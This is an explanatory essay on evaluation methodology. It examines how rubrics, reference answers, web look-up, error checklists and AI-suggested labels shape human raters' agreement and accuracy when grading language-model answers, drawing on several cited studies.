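In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three graders with experience of grading business school work used the instructor's solution but had no shared marking scheme. For each question about a business case, each grader read the solution and wrote a checklist of criteria before seeing the model's answer. The checklists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two checklists for the same question typically differed by 3.6 criteria.

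On the ten answers that all three graders scored, only 46.7% of the pairs of scores (14 of 30) were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Scores could differ this much if one grader's checklist required specific figures, such as the sales needed to break even, while another's required only a discussion of costs, competitors and risks. An answer that discussed all three sensibly but gave no figures would then score 0% on the first checklist and 100% on the second.

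The olympiad experts agreed much more often, but the marking scheme is only one possible reason. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, whereas several business recommendations may be defensible. A fairer test would have the same graders use a common scheme for some answers and their own checklists for others.

After grading, the three raters also saw an automatically generated checklist for each question, and they rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96% of comparisons, they judged that their own checklist and the automatic one either matched well or differed in a valid way. So there seem to be several reasonable checklists for the same question. Giving all the raters the same checklist would probably have raised agreement, but someone would have had to choose it, and that choice could greatly change some answers' scores. Researchers could measure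 the effect of the choice by having two experts write separate checklists and giving each one to half of the panel.

### Model answers

A reference answer saves raters time and helps those who don't know the topic well. It can also lead them to mark down a correct answer that takes another approach, because they start checking whether it resembles the reference instead of whether it is correct. If everyone on the panel does this, they will agree more without grading more accurately.

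Reference answers can contain mistakes too. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked the output of four language models alongside reference texts from the same datasets, such as professionally written news summaries. They found factual errors in 8.3% of the reference texts, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the models' outputs. The crowdworkers were not experts and will have made mistakes, but the result is a good reason to have someone check reference answers before a panel relies on them.

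#### Circular model answers

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* gave reference answers to its automated graders but not to its three physicians. The physicians still agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.852. The paper specifies that this is the single-rater form, so the mean of their three grades would have a reliability of about 0.95.

The physicians had given GPT-4's answers the highest average grade, so the researchers used them as reference answers and removed them from the test. Automated graders then scored the other six models' 150 answers using GPT-4's as a guide, and the researchers compared these scores with the physicians' grades.

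The test therefore used the physicians' opinions twice, first to choose the model answers and then to judge the automated graders. Suppose GPT-4 wrote that a disease is never inherited, and all three physicians wrongly believed the same. They would give its answer a 5, and it would become the model answer. If another model correctly wrote that the disease is sometimes inherited, both the physicians and an automated grader that compared its answer with GPT-4's would give it a low grade. Their agreement would look like evidence that both were right, although both grades came from the same mistake.

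The paper acknowledges that GPT-4's answers could introduce biases specific to that model, but notes that the automated graders still matched the physicians well without model answers. For GPT-4 as a grader, the correlation fell from 0.758 to either 0.661 or 0.690 (the text and the table give different figures). This is fair evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply rewarding answers that resembled its own. The circularity remains, though, because the same three physicians still supplied the standard.

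Model answers helped some of the weaker graders much more. The correlation rose from 0.183 to 0.506 for DeepSeek-R1-14B and from 0.388 to 0.552 for Gemma 3. Human raters who know little about a topic may rely on a model answer in the same way, although the study didn't test this. The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to have a specialist who is not on the panel write the model answers from published sources before grading starts.

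### Letting raters look things up

Researchers can also let raters find their own sources. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still agreed less about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) than about any of the other nine kinds of error. AC1 was 0.94 for whether a model had refused a reasonable request, which raters can judge without research.

Many of the crowdworkers probably looked little up, even though they were allowed to. As a check on attention, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch didn't affect whether the facts were true, and the instructions asked for factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these responses. They also missed more factual errors in confidently written responses, judging by the researchers'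 own careful check of 300 examples. Both results suggest that first impressions influenced verdicts that a search should have settled.

When raters search for sources themselves, their agreement can fall for good reasons. If two reputable guidelines give different doses and half of the panel finds each, any two raters chosen at random will agree about half the time. The disagreement shows researchers that the right grade depends on the guideline, which they would not learn from a panel that used only one. Raters who search separately are also less likely to all repeat one source's mistake.

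That advantage can disappear unnoticed, because raters who type the same question into the same search engine may all read the same first result, which is now often an AI-written summary. The panel then shares a source that the researchers neither chose nor recorded. Free look-up can raise validity, especially for facts that few raters remember, but it could either raise or lower agreement.

### Priming by a list of errors

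A list of errors to check for can affect the grades raters give. Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two groups of crowdworkers. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group first checked the response for a list of errors, such as repetition or irrelevance, and then gave an overall score. In almost every case, the second group's overall scores were more closely related to the listed errors than the first group's were.

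Hosking and colleagues take this as confirmation that the list primed the raters. But part of the effect may arise because the researchers compared both groups' scores with errors marked by the second group, and people's scores will naturally fit their own error marks better than other people's. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

The average score across the five sources of text hardly changed, at 3.65 without the list and 3.59 with it. The order at the top changed, with Falcon 40B ahead of MPT 30B without the list (3.79 to 3.76) and behind it with the list (3.66 to 3.77). Differences this small could easily be chance.

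Priming may be useful. When the crowdworkers chose their own criteria, factual errors lowered their overall scores much less than refusals did. Most people would want the opposite for medical advice, so a list that draws attention to facts could make the scores more valid. The danger is that a whole panel may give less thought to anything the list leaves out, such as drug interactions, than it would have without a list.

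### AI suggestions

A suggested grade influences a rater more directly than a list of errors does. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. When every rater sees the same suggestion, anchoring can raise agreement between raters while making their grades less accurate.

Suppose raters working alone grade 80% of pass-or-fail items correctly, and their errors are independent. They then see suggestions from an AI system that is right 70% of the time. On each item, a rater has a 50% chance of accepting the suggestion without checking it, and otherwise grades the item as before.

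| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 73% |
| One rater is right | 80% | 75% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 79% |
| AI system matches the majority | 66% | 87% |

The raters agree more and the panel is wrong twice as often. The system also looks far better than it is, because its suggestions influenced the labels that researchers use to judge it. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the panel's majority would be right 91% of the time, slightly more often than without help. So suggestions can raise validity, but only if they are very accurate, and the raters' agreement won't show whether they are.

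#### An experiment with an unaided control group

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar jump in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, the crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked alone, and the others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

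| | Worked alone | Saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain-text suggestions) |

GPT-4's labels did not change, so its F1 score rose by 0.32 only because the people had changed theirs. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. The number of excerpts in which the majority found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from four without help to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions.

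GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. People who worked alone took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw the suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The people who saw suggestions felt more confident.

The experiment can't show that the labels got worse, because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation and there was no independent record of the correct ones. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. But the rise in agreement isn't evidence that the labels improved, and researchers shouldn't use labels made this way to evaluate the model that suggested them.

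#### Which wrong suggestions people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers knew the correct answers and had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

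People caught 82% of wrong figures that were spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. This is worrying for specialised answers, where the dangerous errors are often of this kind. However, everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these errors people would have made without them, and the 31% may mostly reflect a hard task.

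The researchers also varied the conditions at random. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how people handled the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A grading form that requires a written reason only when a rater disagrees with the AI could have the same effect, and asking for a reason either way would avoid it.

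Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, for fewer than half of the participants. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they work. The result supports including people with different views of AI on a panel, but not recruiting only sceptics, because they also rejected more correct figures.

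#### Whether experts would resist better

Both experiments used crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave the study of experts to future work. Experts might do better, since they know the rules that Beck and colleagues' participants found hard. A pharmacist, for example, is more likely than a layperson to notice that a suggested grade overlooks a drug interaction. But an expert with 200 answers to grade by the end of the day also has a strong reason to accept a plausible suggestion.

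Two studies of more experienced raters offer some indirect evidence. The computer scientists in Hwang and colleagues' study seldom insisted on their own judgement when it differed from an automated grader's. Patel and colleagues' business graders preferred the automated score, or considered it equivalent to their own, in 74% of comparisons. Neither result shows whether these people were correcting real mistakes or deferring to the automated grader. But both groups had recorded their own judgements first, so the researchers still had grades that the AI hadn't influenced.

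Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues for the same order, on the grounds that people who see a machine's verdict first tend to approve it without much thought. In the proposed design, experts decide which points an answer must include, should include or should avoid, and a language model then tidies the wording and searches every answer for those points. The paper presents a prototype tool but does not yet test whether the resulting grades are better.

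The experts may also miss essential points that every model left out, because they find the points by reading the models' answers. Dietz recommends hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of the answers to limit bias, but that wouldn't help with this problem. Asking experts to list the essential points before they read any answers would make such gaps easier to notice.

### What a study should record

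A reader can't judge how far raters' materials shaped their grades unless the study describes those materials. The record can be short.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Materials that raters could use | The hospital's guideline and web search, but no AI tools |
| Materials that each rater did use | Rater 2 opened the guideline for 31 of 50 answers and searched the web for six |
| Versions | The guideline's edition, the dates of the searches, and the name and version of any AI system |
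| First and final grades | 4 before opening the guideline and 2 after, because the recommended dose is lower |

Vollmer and colleagues give the guideline's registration number and edition, so anyone can check what the correct answers were based on. The crowdworkers who were free to use Google showed that a list of permitted materials is not enough by itself. Asking raters whether they used a chatbot is also worthwhile, because a rater working from home can easily paste an answer into one.

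The first grade is the most useful of these records. Two raters might agree on 70 of 100 answers before they open a guideline and on 92 afterwards. The panel size should be based on the earlier grades, as with grades given before a discussion. The changed grades show where the guideline made a difference, and a specialist outside the panel could check a sample of them against newer evidence. The guideline made the grades more valid if most of the changes corrected mistakes, but if many of them turned a right grade into a wrong one, the raters were agreeing on the guideline's errors.

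First grades take extra time, and raters may be reluctant to change a grade they have already written down, even after the guideline has shown it to be wrong. To measure a guideline's effect properly, a study should therefore also divide the answers at random, so that raters grade half with the guideline and half without it. As with training, including some answers with known errors would show whether the grades had improved.
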